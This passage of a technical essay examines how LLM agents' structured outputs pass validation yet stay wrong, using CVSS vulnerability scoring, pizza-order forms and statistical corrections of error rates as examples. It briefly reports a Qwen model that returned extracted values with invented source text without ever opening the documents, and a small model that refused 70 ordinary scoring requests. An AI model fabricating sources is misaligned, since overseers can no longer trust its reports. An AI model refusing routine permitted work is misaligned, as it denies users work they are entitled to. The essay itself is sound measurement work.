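The pizza results show that a format can be less accurate and still safer. Besides JSON and plain words, Ahmed and colleagues tested a terse symbolic code. On the Qwen model, it was slightly less accurate than JSON, at 79.7%, but its wrong-but-valid rate was only 8.3%, against 14.9% for JSON. More of its mistakes failed to parse, so software could catch them. Plain words did best on both measures, largely because the model could write "no onions" much as a customer would say it, without translating it into a special construct. With plain words, 4.6% of orders on the Qwen model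 failed to parse, and these failures are useful as warnings. If a developer used masking to prevent these failures and the other outputs stayed the same, the wrong-but-valid rate would be between 4.5% and 9.1%, depending on how many of those orders were then right.

These models are all small and the tasks are narrow, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to large hosted models. But the gap between valid and correct output also appears in larger models. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one type of document, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. On a financial schema with 369 fields, however, no model produced any valid output, so a large enough schema can make even strong models fail in a way that a validity check would catch.

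*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared 22 models and five ways of asking for JSON, using 995 test cases based on workplace e-mails. The right prompting strategy ensured valid structure, especially for weaker models, but it increased the number of errors in the values. Some increase is to be expected when more outputs parse, because an output that doesn't parse has no values to count as wrong, so the models didn't necessarily get worse at reading the e-mails.

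### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Format constraints replace loud failures with silent ones, and some researchers believe they also make models wrong more often. Tam and colleagues (2024) reported lower accuracy when models had to reason inside JSON, and Nguyen and colleagues recount that several later papers attributed such losses to constrained decoding. Ray's calendar test is among the strongest evidence for this view. The required entry was the same in both modes and every output was valid, but accuracy fell by 43.5 points.

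Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons changed the prompt or the expected format along with the decoding. In their tests they held both fixed, and masking matched or improved accuracy for all ten models they used to solve tasks. Part of that gain comes from strict scoring, since they counted a correct JSON answer as a failure if the model had wrapped it in formatting marks, which much ordinary software would strip. But strict scoring did not affect Qwen3-8B's result on the eight-name task, where its JSON was always readable and its accuracy was 34.4% with or without the mask.

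That is what the mechanism predicts, because if greedy decoding already produces a form that the mask permits, the most probable token at each step survives and the output can't change. Ray's calendar result is hard to reconcile with this unless the two modes differed in something besides the removal of invalid tokens. The decoding software may have enforced a narrower format than the validity check required, for example by fixing the order of the fields, or the prompts or sampling settings may have differed. Ray's experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The software may matter, because the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, changed when Ray ran the same constraint on a different serving engine. Unlike the other two models, it also did better with enforced JSON than with requested JSON in the main test.

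So masking alone is probably not what lowers accuracy. The format the model has to work in is a more likely cause, and results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it can lower accuracy. On a four-name version of the letter task, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 65.2% when it reasoned in ordinary text before writing the JSON answer. The answer was constrained in both cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%. The gap seems to shrink as models get larger, at least on simple tasks like this one.

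Singh and colleagues also tested schema enforcement by the provider, but only on three models and the 115 meeting transcripts. Enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4's output passed the schema less often with enforcement (80.8%) than without it (86.9%), so a provider's enforcement doesn't always guarantee schema-valid output, although in theory it should.

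For the classifying agent, both camps recommend much the same approach, which is to let the model reason through the report in ordinary text and impose the form only when it writes the labels. Ray calls this "reason free, constrain late". In a small trial with four models, it raised accuracy to 40.7%, from 26.8% with a form that had room only for the answer. Every output was valid when the form was imposed late, so the other 59.3% were silent errors.

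## Which errors stay invisible, and to which check

Whether an error goes unnoticed depends on the information available to the check. The schema check misses the false C:H on report 4127, but comparing the classification with the report can reveal it. An inspector can therefore sort handoff errors by the least information needed to catch them.

*Data Validation* (2020), by van der Loo and de Jonge, describes a scheme of this kind from official statistics. Each stored value is identified by four things: the type of object it belongs to, the particular object, the time of measurement and the variable. A rule's level is how many of the four vary among the values it uses. "No age is negative" checks one value at a time, so it is at level 0. "Employed people are at least 15" compares two variables of the same person, so it is at level 1. In a level 4 rule, all four vary. The table below applies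 the same idea to handoffs and extends it to free text and to facts that nobody has stored. Each check can also use the information in the rows above it.

| Least information needed | Message | What gives the error away |
|---|---|---|
| one field of the message | attack vector "remote" | "remote" is not on the permitted list |
| several fields together | account needed "no", privileges required "low" | the two fields contradict each other |
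| the contract | insurance payout of €1,310 | the policy allows €810 |
| the source document | confidentiality "high" for report 4127 | the account in the report could already read every record |
| facts outside the source | "network" and three "high" impacts for a flaw in the program curl | the fault occurs only if curl's own user asks for a wait of weeks |

Errors in the top row can be common. *Zero-MELO* (2026), a study of gesture recognition, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash name small gestures in video clips, using exact names from a list. Depending on the model and dataset, between 0.79% and 7.89% of clips got at least one name that wasn't on the list, such as "Touching or scratching jaw". A check against the list can catch these errors, but the count leaves out every clip where the model picked a listed name for the wrong gesture.

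Fixing a visible error can also leave a less visible one in place. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) found that, across nine model configurations, the most common failure, formatting marks around the output, often hid a second violation. The same can happen with errors from different rows of the table. If a form contains both "remote" and a false C:H, the schema check rejects it because of "remote", somebody corrects that field, and the form then passes with the false C:H still in it.

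The second row needs a form with some redundancy. CVSS allows every combination of its eight labels, so the example assumes that the company has added a ninth field, "account needed". If that field contradicts one of the labels, a check can show that one of the two is wrong, but not which. Even a standard format may need a check of this kind. The code for the CVSS 3.0 calculator, in a copy on Code Climate, tests a vector string against a pattern of permitted metrics and values. According to a comment in the code, the pattern doesn't detect repeated or missing metrics. A string with both AV:N and AV:L would pass, and a program that reads the first entry would compute a different score from one that reads the last.

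The €1,310 payout comes from one of the test workflows in which Elina tried out the handoff checker. The amount is a valid value that another customer's policy might allow, and it is wrong only because it breaks this customer's policy.

The NVD contains real disagreements of the kind described in the fourth row. The organisation that registered CVE-2021-26725 rated its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "high". An NVD analyst kept the confidentiality rating but changed the other two to "none", commenting that no such impacts had been identified. The formula gives 7.2 for the organisation's labels and 4.9 for the analyst's. The higher rating could still be right, because the organisation may have known something it didn't publish, so a check against the source can establish only that the text doesn't support a label.

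In August 2023, the public list of vulnerabilities gained a one-sentence entry about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It said that a crafted retry delay could cause an integer overflow, in which a number is too large for its storage space, but not where an attacker had to be or what the attacker would gain. The blog post *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) complained that the NVD had nevertheless graded the flaw 9.8. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2020-19909* shows that on 5 September NIST replaced the labels with a local attack vector, low privileges and a low impact on availability alone, which gives a score of 3.3. The project's own notice, curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), denies that there is any vulnerability, but MITRE, which maintains the list, refused to withdraw the entry. The original sentence contained too little information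 for a comparison with it to settle which of these three answers was right.

### Moving an error to a cheaper check

The rows classify individual errors rather than kinds of label, and the same mistake can belong in different rows depending on what the message contains. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four open models turn 300 restaurant orders into forms. One customer wrote, "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, accepted the order. A program with access to the menu can catch the conflict if the form records the allergy. If the model leaves the allergy out, the form looks like an ordinary order for noodles, and only the customer's words show the danger. Li found errors in preserving allergens in 4.7% of the orders when the provider enforced the schema.

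Simple checks may have fewer errors to find as models improve. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest of Li's models, produced valid forms for all 300 orders, but 56 were wrong. It made no mistakes on the 60 orders that asked for something not on the menu, and it accepted none that the menu, an allergy or a diet should have ruled out. It failed on 11 of the 30 orders with a negated ingredient and 9 of the 30 in which a change applied to only some of the items. A check generally needs the customer's text to find errors like these. Li's scoring is strict, and some of the 56 errors may be harmless, such as a missing default size.

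Even a comparison with the source can miss a faulty process if the answer happens to be right. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a Qwen model that had to extract values from component datasheets. The software forced the model's output into the answer schema from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model could never open the document. It still returned correct values, along with invented source text. A test that compared the values with the datasheets passed them, although nothing in the process would have made the next value correct. The fault appeared only in the record of tool calls, which was empty.

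### Why message-only checks are limited

Suppose a message *m* is correct for case *a* and wrong for case *b*, and both cases could reach the agent. A check that gets only the message is a function *v* that turns each message into "accept" or "reject". Because *m* is the same in both cases, *v(m)* is the same too.

- If *v(m)* is "accept", the error in case *b* passes.
- If *v(m)* is "reject", the check stops the correct message about case *a*.

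The check cannot accept *m* for *a* and reject it for *b*, because its input is the same in both cases. Rejecting *m* at random with probability *p* doesn't help, because it stops a share *p* of both the errors and the correct messages.

In the vulnerability pipeline, *m* could be the form with the false C:H and *b* could be report 4127. Case *a* would then be a flaw that gives the attacker both read and write access for the first time. Such flaws exist, since real NVD entries have this vector. In Li's benchmark, a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and a model ordered both with avocado. The same form would be correct for a customer who wanted avocado in both.

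The same limit applies to a check that also receives other information *k*, such as the contract. Its verdict is *v(m, k)*, so it must be the same in any two cases that share both *m* and *k*. Extra information helps only if it differs between the case where the message is right and the case where it is wrong. In the avocado example, a check could tell the two orders apart using the customers' words, but not using the menu. If two different flaws produced identical one-sentence reports, even a perfect reader couldn't tell them apart from the reports alone.

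Van der Loo and de Jonge define a validation function as one that returns "true" for at least one possible dataset and "false" for at least one other. If every permitted combination of labels is correct for some possible flaw and the company tolerates no false alarms, a message-only check must accept every permitted combination, so under this definition it doesn't validate the labels. In practice, some combinations may never describe a real flaw, and a check could reject those without false alarms. It would still miss errors that produce a combination that real flaws also have.

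The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that a message is correct. Elina warns against reading "no alert" as "validated correct", because the defect may never have arisen, the agent may have corrected it, an earlier check may have stopped the run, or the rule may have read the wrong field. According to the proof, the check may also lack the information to tell a right message from a wrong one, however carefully it is configured.

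### Treating rare labels as suspect

A check arguably doesn't need certainty. If hardly any flaws require physical access, a form with the value "physical" deserves suspicion even though that value is permitted. The idea has a long history in statistics. Van der Loo and de Jonge distinguish strict logical limits from softer ones based on experience, such as an expectation that an economic sector won't grow by more than 5% in a quarter. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026), an overview of methods, includes distributional tests of whether data are reasonable.

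Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 reports describe flaws that require physical access, and the agent labels all 10 correctly. It also mislabels 5 other flaws as "physical" and 40 network flaws as "local". A rule that stops every "physical" form catches 5 of the 45 errors but misses the 40 with the common label "local". It also stops the 10 correct "physical" forms, so two out of three alarms are false.

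More generally, let *r* be the share of cases for which the rare label is correct, *h* the chance that the agent assigns it when it should, and *e* the chance that the agent assigns it when it shouldn't. The share of stopped messages that are wrong is

```
e × (1 − r) / ( e × (1 − r) + h × r )
```

The rule works best when mistakes produce the label more often than real cases do. If only 1 of the 1,000 flaws required physical access and the agent wrongly gave 5 others that label, 5 of the 6 alarms would be justified. The sixth would stop the correct report, and this would happen every time a flaw that required physical access was correctly labeled.

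A rule based on rarity is consistent with the proof. It uses past messages as well as the current one, but those past messages are the same whether the current "physical" is right or wrong, so the rule can't distinguish the two cases. It will either flag the label when it is right or accept it when it is wrong, and rarity gives a better basis for choosing between those mistakes.

Checks can stop rare but correct cases, which can matter a great deal to the people involved. In Elina's test workflows, a check stopped eight correct handoffs because it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as missing content. It stopped four more in which the agent had rightly refused an insurance claim, because it compared the €0 payout with the amount for a payable claim.

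### The right label on the wrong case

Suppose the agent processes reports 4127 and 4128 in one batch, labels both flaws correctly, but swaps the two report numbers. Both forms pass validation. The swap doesn't change how often each label or score occurs that month, so a distributional test finds nothing either. A reviewer who compares each set of labels with the text the agent took it from will find the labels correct. To catch the swap, the reviewer has to open the report stored under the number on the form.

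A program can do part of this work when an identifier should stay the same across handoffs. In Elina's insurance workflow, the policyholder's identifier changed between the agent that checked coverage and the agent that reviewed the medical details, and a comparison with earlier handoffs exposed the change. That comparison needs a trustworthy earlier value, which in the vulnerability pipeline could be the number the intake system assigned before the agent ran.

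Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems and sorted the errors they found in messages between agents. They classed 27.3% of these errors as referential drift, in which a name, pronoun or record key no longer refers to the same thing for both agents. This category also includes cases where two agents use different names for the same object, so the share of errors that attach a result to the wrong case must be smaller. Lin and colleagues don't count those errors separately.

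A subtler version occurs within a single report. Oracle scores each vulnerability in its own products individually when it publishes CVSS ratings. Suppose a customer describes two flaws in one email, a data leak that anyone can trigger over the network and a crash that requires a login on the machine. If the agent combines "network" from the leak with "high" availability impact from the crash, the form describes a flaw that doesn't exist. A reviewer who checks each label separately against the email will find support for every one.

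### A definition that changes on one side only

The sender and receiver can define the same word differently. In CVSS 3.0, attack complexity was "high" if an attack worked only when the target had a particular configuration. In version 3.1, the assessor assumes the target has that configuration. A flaw rated "high" for this reason alone therefore becomes "low", as Oracle explains, and its score rises.

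Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without an account or another person's help, but only if the administrator has switched on a certain option. Scope is unchanged and all three impacts are "high". Under the CVSS 3.1 definitions, the attack complexity is "low" and the flaw scores 9.8, which is Critical. If the agent's instructions still contain the 3.0 definition, it labels the attack complexity "high", and the 3.1 formula gives 8.1, which is only High. Both versions permit "low" and "high", so the wrong label still fits the schema. A reviewer using the 3.0 definitions would also confirm the label, even after reading the vulnerability report carefully.

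FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 also changes the attack vector, extending "adjacent" to restricted networks such as virtual private networks. Version 3.0 was ambiguous about these, according to *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a summary by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Under version 3.0, two assessors could reasonably have chosen different labels for the same flaw.

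Organisations adopt new versions of CVSS on different dates. According to NVD's *CVSS 3.1 Official Support* (2019), NVD analysts would apply the version 3.1 guidance to all new and re-analysed entries from 10 September 2019, and the site would show which guidance each vector followed. Oracle adopted version 3.1 in July 2020. For about ten months, the two organisations could have given the same flaw different labels, each correct under its own definitions. A check can detect such a mismatch only if it has the version of the definitions each side used, which the eight labels don't include.

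Even a shared version number may not prevent misreadings. Under Oracle's interpretation, a flaw in a database component is "local" if the attacker must first connect to an SQL interpreter, the program that accepts database commands. Oracle points out that someone could carry out such an attack remotely over a network. An engineer who takes "local" to mean that the attacker must sit at the machine would misjudge the danger, although the label is correct by Oracle's rules.

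### A parser that takes the first label

When an agent answers in ordinary text, a separate program, the parser, has to pick out the label, and it can turn a correct answer into a wrong message. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Under the rules in the prompt, debt payments below 30% of income meant low risk, 30% to 50% medium and more than 50% high, and missed payments could also raise the level. This borrower's debt payments are 40% of income, so the correct answer is "medium".

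One version of the prompt asked for the classification first and an explanation on the next line. Garcia-Lorite and Merino ran it 100 times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. In some replies, the model wrote "High risk", worked out the 40%, and then changed its answer to "Medium risk". This can happen because the prompt makes the model write a label before the calculation. A parser that takes the first label would then pass "high" to the next component. When the researchers scored the replies by their final conclusions, every answer to this prompt was correct.

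The receiver gets a permitted value and no sign that the agent withdrew it. Someone who compares the label with the borrower's figures would find the error but would probably blame the model. Only the full reply shows that the parser caused the error, so a company that stores just the extracted label can't trace the error to it.

A parser that takes the last label can also fail, because the model might correctly answer "medium" and then add that two missed payments would make the borrower high risk. Asking for only the label removes the parsing problem but also leaves the model no room to correct itself. In the same experiment, some prompts that asked the model to review its figures and return only the category did worse.

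### Errors that always point the same way

The only wrong classification Garcia-Lorite and Merino observed was "high" for a medium-risk borrower. Errors like this don't cancel out. If an agent's mistakes all raise a score by one point, the average rises with every mistake, whereas it would stay about right over many cases if half of them lowered the score by one point instead.

A reasonable policy for missing information can have the same effect. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for McAfee (DEFUNCT) as of 10/29/2021* (2021), the vendor rated CVE-2020-7269 as "adjacent" with user interaction required. The NIST analyst chose "network", citing a lack of available information, and "none" for user interaction because the analyst had identified none. Both values have the highest weight in their fields. If the vendor was right, the two choices together multiply exploitability by 1.88. Such defaults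 can never make the score too low, which may be what a cautious organisation wants. The default "local" for missing fields, described earlier, would usually make it too low.

Such errors are hard to notice one at a time. A reviewer who looks at a single form finds a defensible judgement about an unclear report. Running the agent again is likely to produce the same label, and a second agent with the same instructions may well agree, in which case comparing their labels doesn't reveal the error. If the error raises every score by about the same amount, even the order of the queue stays the same, although more reports are rated High. The pattern can be detected only by collecting many cases, establishing the correct labels independently and counting the mistakes in each direction.

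## Estimating how much harm a given error rate does

An agent that gets 5% of its labels wrong may put a few reports in the wrong place in the repair queue, or it may fill most of the queue with false alarms. The effect depends on how common each correct label is, which label the agent returns when it is wrong, and how much the formula then changes the score. A team that knows these things can calculate the harm without finding any mislabelled reports.

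### From an error rate to a queue

Let *π(t)* be the share of reports whose correct labels are *t*, and let *f* be the scoring formula, as before. The confusion matrix *M* gives the chance *M(t, ℓ)* that the agent returns labels *ℓ* when *t* is correct. Engineers treat a report as urgent if its score reaches a threshold *τ*. The sums run over all pairs of correct and returned labels:

```
Expected shift in score = Σ π(t) × M(t,ℓ) × [ f(ℓ) − f(t) ]
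Share wrongly urgent    = Σ π(t) × M(t,ℓ)   where f(t) < τ ≤ f(ℓ)
Share wrongly waiting   = Σ π(t) × M(t,ℓ)   where f(ℓ) < τ ≤ f(t)
```

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports that resemble the flaw in the record-keeping application, the correct confidentiality label is C:N for 900, which should score 6.5, and C:H for the other 100, which should score 8.1. The threshold is 7.0, where the High level begins. The agent mislabels 5% of the reports in each group, assigning C:H instead of C:N or the reverse.

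| Correct score | Reports | Agent's labels give 6.5 | Agent's labels give 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| 8.1 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| all | 1,000 | 860 | 140 |

With a 5% error rate, the urgent queue grows from 100 reports to 140, and 45 of the 140, or 32%, don't belong there. That share is much higher than 5% because there are nine times as many ordinary reports to mislabel as urgent ones. Five urgent flaws are left out of the queue and wait for the next release.

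The errors hardly change the average score. They raise 45 scores by 1.6 points and lower 5 by 1.6, a net gain of 64 points over 1,000 reports, or 0.064 per report. The mean rises from 6.660 to 6.724, so a dashboard that rounds to one decimal shows 6.7 either way.

The same agent does very different damage if the mix of reports changes:

| Truly urgent, of 1,000 | Urgent queue | In the queue by mistake | Urgent but missed | Shift in mean score |
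|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 | +0.064 |
| 20 | 68 | 49 (72%) | 1 | +0.077 |

With 500 urgent reports, the queue is the right length and the mean score is exact, but 50 reports are in the wrong place. A company that tracked only queue length and mean score would conclude that the agent made no mistakes.

To estimate harm from the counts, someone has to judge how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the main example, there are nine needless interruptions for every missed flaw, so the missed flaws do more harm overall only if one missed flaw is worse than nine interruptions. That may well be true of a flaw that attackers are likely to use.

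The two kinds of mistake also interact when engineers are short of time. Suppose they can handle 100 reports from the urgent queue each month. All 140 reports in the queue score 8.1, so the engineers can't use the score to choose among them. If they pick at random, they reach about 68 of the 95 that are actually urgent. The other 27 wait, along with the 5 urgent reports that never entered the queue, so about a third of the urgent flaws go unrepaired that month, although the agent missed only 5% of them.

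The example has only one uncertain field. A confusion matrix for all eight fields together would need 2,592 rows and 2,592 columns, and no company has enough checked reports to fill it. It is easier to have people determine the correct labels for a sample of reports, score each report with both the original and the correct labels, and count the shifts and crossings directly.

### Correcting the total but not the single case

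In practice, the company knows only that the agent's labels put 140 of its 1,000 reports above the threshold, not that 100 are urgent. It can audit a sample to estimate the agent's error rates, then use those rates to work back to the true share of urgent reports.

Sensitivity, *q₁*, is the share of truly urgent reports that the agent's labels make urgent. Specificity, *q₀*, is the share of ordinary reports that they leave ordinary. If *θ* is the true share of urgent reports, the observed share *p* consists of urgent reports that the agent caught and ordinary ones that it mislabelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from this relationship and solves it for *θ*:

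```
p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)
θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)
  = (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 0.10
```

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978. It recovers the correct total of 100 urgent reports from an observed 140.

The formula can't identify which 100 reports belong in the queue. Of those 100, 95 are in the queue and 5 are outside it, and the formula can't tell which of the queued reports are among the 95. A manager can use the corrected total to plan how many engineers the team needs, but an engineer looking at report 4127 in the queue learns only that it has a 68% chance of belonging there.

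The correction is also only as accurate as the error rates used in it. When urgent reports are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would be 11.3%. If instead the specificity were 0.90, it would be 4.7%. Suppose auditors check 100 ordinary reports and find 5 mistakes. The specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98, which puts the corrected share between about 4% and 13%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

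With too few checked cases, the formula can return impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue, then corrected the resulting rates with this formula. For Amazon's catalogue, the corrected rates were plausible, between 44.4% and 65.4%. For the film collection MovieLens, the estimate of specificity rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In the same study, the judge's 8 false positives and 16 false negatives partly cancelled, so 24 mistakes shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

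Another problem arises when *q₀* + *q₁* is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable and the range of plausible answers can widen sharply. The agent is then marking urgent and ordinary reports as urgent at nearly the same rate, so its output gives almost no information about the true share.

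One way to show the uncertainty is to repeat the correction many times with slightly different inputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a classifier that judged whether pairs taken from different peer reviews were similar. The classifier had matched human judgement on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers randomly redrew the sample of papers and both error rates, then applied the correction. They took the uncertainty interval from the spread of the results.

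Such an interval does not cover the risk that the error rates have changed. The peer-review study assumed that they were the same across 65,704 pairs, which the researchers call plausible but untested, as the checked pairs included none in which both reviewers were human. For vulnerability scores, there is evidence that error rates do not always carry over. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave early reports from bug trackers and mailing lists to a model trained on the NVD's tidy descriptions. Its average error rose from 0.89 points to 1.31. A company that measured its agent's error rates on published descriptions would be using the wrong rates to correct totals for raw emails.

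### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Newer estimators avoid separate error rates. They use the audited reports to measure how far the agent's total is off, and then adjust the total for all reports by that amount. The best known are prediction-powered inference and its refinement PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with Rogan-Gladen. In words, the estimate is

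```
human share in the sample + λ × (agent's share overall − agent's share in the sample)
```

Suppose auditors draw 200 of the 1,000 reports at random and find that 22, or 11%, are urgent. The agent labeled 30 of those 200 urgent, or 15%, and 14% of all 1,000, so the sample seems to contain slightly more urgent reports than the whole. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 11% + (14% − 15%) = 10%. With *λ* = 0, the agent's labels have no effect and the estimate stays at 11%. PPI++ uses the *λ* that makes the estimate least variable, so a poor agent's labels get little weight. The same arithmetic works for an average score.

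*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that error rates measured once for Rogan-Gladen can in principle be reused on other data, if the judge's behaviour stays the same. PPI++ needs human labels from the data being analysed. For the vulnerability pipeline, the auditors would have to choose between trusting last quarter's error rates and paying for new labels each month.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) keeps the Rogan-Gladen estimator and adds a confidence interval, along with a rule for dividing human effort between the two groups to shorten that interval. In the example above, most of the effort should go into ordinary reports because the estimate depends heavily on specificity. None of these methods corrects individual scores.

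### How models score bug bounty reports

Estimating the harm requires real error rates, and the most relevant ones come from the kind of text the company's agent reads. Feng and colleagues collected 4,281 public reports from two bug bounty platforms, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws. They used 240 reports from one platform, Huntr, as a test set. For each report, the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a full CVSS vector, which served as the correct answer. The set contained 43 Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium and 25 Low reports, and one with a score of zero.

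Eight models scored every report. One prompt asked only for a score, another asked the model to reason through the metrics first, and the other two were the same prompts with a worked example added. DeepSeek-R1 reasons without being asked, so it got only two of the four prompts, which left 30 combinations of model and prompt.

At best, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B each gave 49.58% of reports the right severity level. Answering Medium every time would have been right for 39.17%, and a statistical model based on word frequencies was right for 42.92%. With 240 reports, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled reports) raised one small model to 56.25%, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

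Some of the small models' failures were easy to notice. With the plainest prompt, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 70 reports, and Mistral-7B answered a different question 116 times. Adding a worked example to the prompt reduced such failures, but small models then occasionally scored the example instead of the report. This error can pass unnoticed because the score is still a permitted value.

The errors were large, with even the most accurate combination off by 1.58 points on average. In every combination, at least 14.6% of scores were off by more than three points. The scores also tended to be too high. Combinations overestimated between 45.4% and 91.0% of the reports and underestimated between 7.2% and 47.9%. One combination may have erred about equally in both directions, since 45.4% and 47.9% could belong to the same one, but the tendency to overestimate is clear across the 30. The mix of reports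 doesn't explain it, because the set has more Critical reports, which can hardly be overestimated, than Low ones, which can hardly be underestimated.

With a worked example in the prompt, no model correctly classified more than one of the 25 Low reports, and seven of the eight models put too many reports into High. Feng and colleagues suggest that this happens because one plausible route of attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires that no worse route exists, which reports seldom establish.

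To find out how the models went wrong, the researchers read their reasoning on four reports and identified three misreadings:

- *Possible harm read as actual harm.* The models counted what an attacker might do next, as with the report about overwritten files described earlier.
- *Extensive damage read as a change of scope.* An older CVSS specification describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged, because the same authority governs Word and those files. All eight models answered "changed".
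- *Missing information read as the worst case.* Models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then chose the more severe label.

The last of these is harder to call an error than the other two. NIST analysts chose "network" in two cases described earlier because they lacked information, and FIRST's guide recommends a "reasonable worst case" for flaws in software libraries. If a company adopts the worst case as its policy, the calculation above shows how much longer the queue becomes.

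There is also less evidence for the misreadings than for the drift. The misreadings come from four reports, and Feng and colleagues have not counted how often each occurs across the 240.

The text that the models read also tends to overstate severity. Rewards on bug bounty platforms typically grow with severity, so researchers have a reason to describe the worst that a flaw could lead to. More careful reading therefore doesn't fully remove the problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their form for separating claims from observed effects also gives reporters a specific place to overstate.

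The models are the study's most obvious weakness. Most were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in October 2026, and the two current ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, scored only four reports. The researchers attribute this to a lack of funding. They also argue that capability made little difference within their set, since DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o, but that set covers a narrow range from which to predict how newer models would do.

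The answers treated as correct are uncertain too. The Huntr and NVD labels differ on three of those four reports. The scores are 9.3 and 8.8 for one flaw and 9.4 and 9.8 for another, and the third is the e-mail flaw discussed earlier. A vector that a vendor negotiated with someone whose reward depends on it may be too high. If so, the models overestimated by more than the figures show.

### Error rates on published descriptions

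Larger studies use the short descriptions that accompany entries in public databases. These are easier to score than raw reports because someone has already confirmed the flaw and summarised it. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on more than 31,000 descriptions with a median length of 271 characters. GPT-5 did best, with 78.99% of labels correct on average, compared with 57.40% for always choosing the most common label. GPT-4o reached 73.04%, so the newer model was more accurate on this task.

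| Metric | Most common label | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.65% | 87.96% |
| Attack complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% |
| Privileges required | 49.51% | 71.61% |
| User interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% |
| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% |
| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% |
| Integrity | 37.30% | 78.10% |
| Availability | 39.65% | 67.95% |

GPT-5's 84.66% accuracy on attack complexity is less than one percentage point better than an agent would get by answering "low" every time. Every mistake that agent made would raise the score. In an earlier example, changing the complexity from "high" to "low" raised the score from 8.1 to 9.8.

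The models also tended to fail on the same entries. For availability, all six were wrong on 28.7% of entries. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained classifiers to combine the six models' answers, but this raised average accuracy only from 78.55% to 79.54% on the entries set aside for testing. They attribute many of the shared errors to descriptions that leave out the fact needed to classify the entry.

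The calculation at the start of this section needs a count of reports on each side of a threshold. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) supplies one. Dixit and colleagues did the study because NIST stopped labelling most new vulnerabilities on 15 April 2026. It now labels only those that attackers are known to exploit or that affect federal or critical software. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, on entries from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 entries from 2024. Code computed the scores from the predicted labels.

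The model got the severity level right for 69.9% of entries, and its scores were only 0.33 points too high on average. But it rated 7,568 entries Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and only 48.7% of its Critical ratings agreed with the NVD. The Critical queue therefore contains about 3,900 false entries and is missing about 1,100 real ones. As in the 1,000-report example, the mean shifted modestly while the queue grew much more, to about 58% longer than it should be. The model recognised only 11.4% of Low entries, as poor a result as in the bug bounty study.

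Systems with the same accuracy can produce different queues. Dixit and colleagues also trained a much simpler statistical model on word frequencies. When it predicted the severity level directly, it was right 67.1% of the time and found 50.7% of the Critical entries. When it predicted the eight labels and code applied the formula, its accuracy was the same, but it found 73.3% of the Critical entries and put 7,755 entries in the Critical queue instead of roughly 4,700. A company that fears missed flaws would prefer the second version, but one with few engineers might prefer the first because its queue is shorter.

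When Dixit and colleagues applied the formula to their word-frequency model's labels, that model drifted upwards by 0.33 points, the same amount as the language model. This counts against the view of Feng and colleagues, who believe that the upward drift is specific to language models because their own word-frequency model put most reports into Medium.

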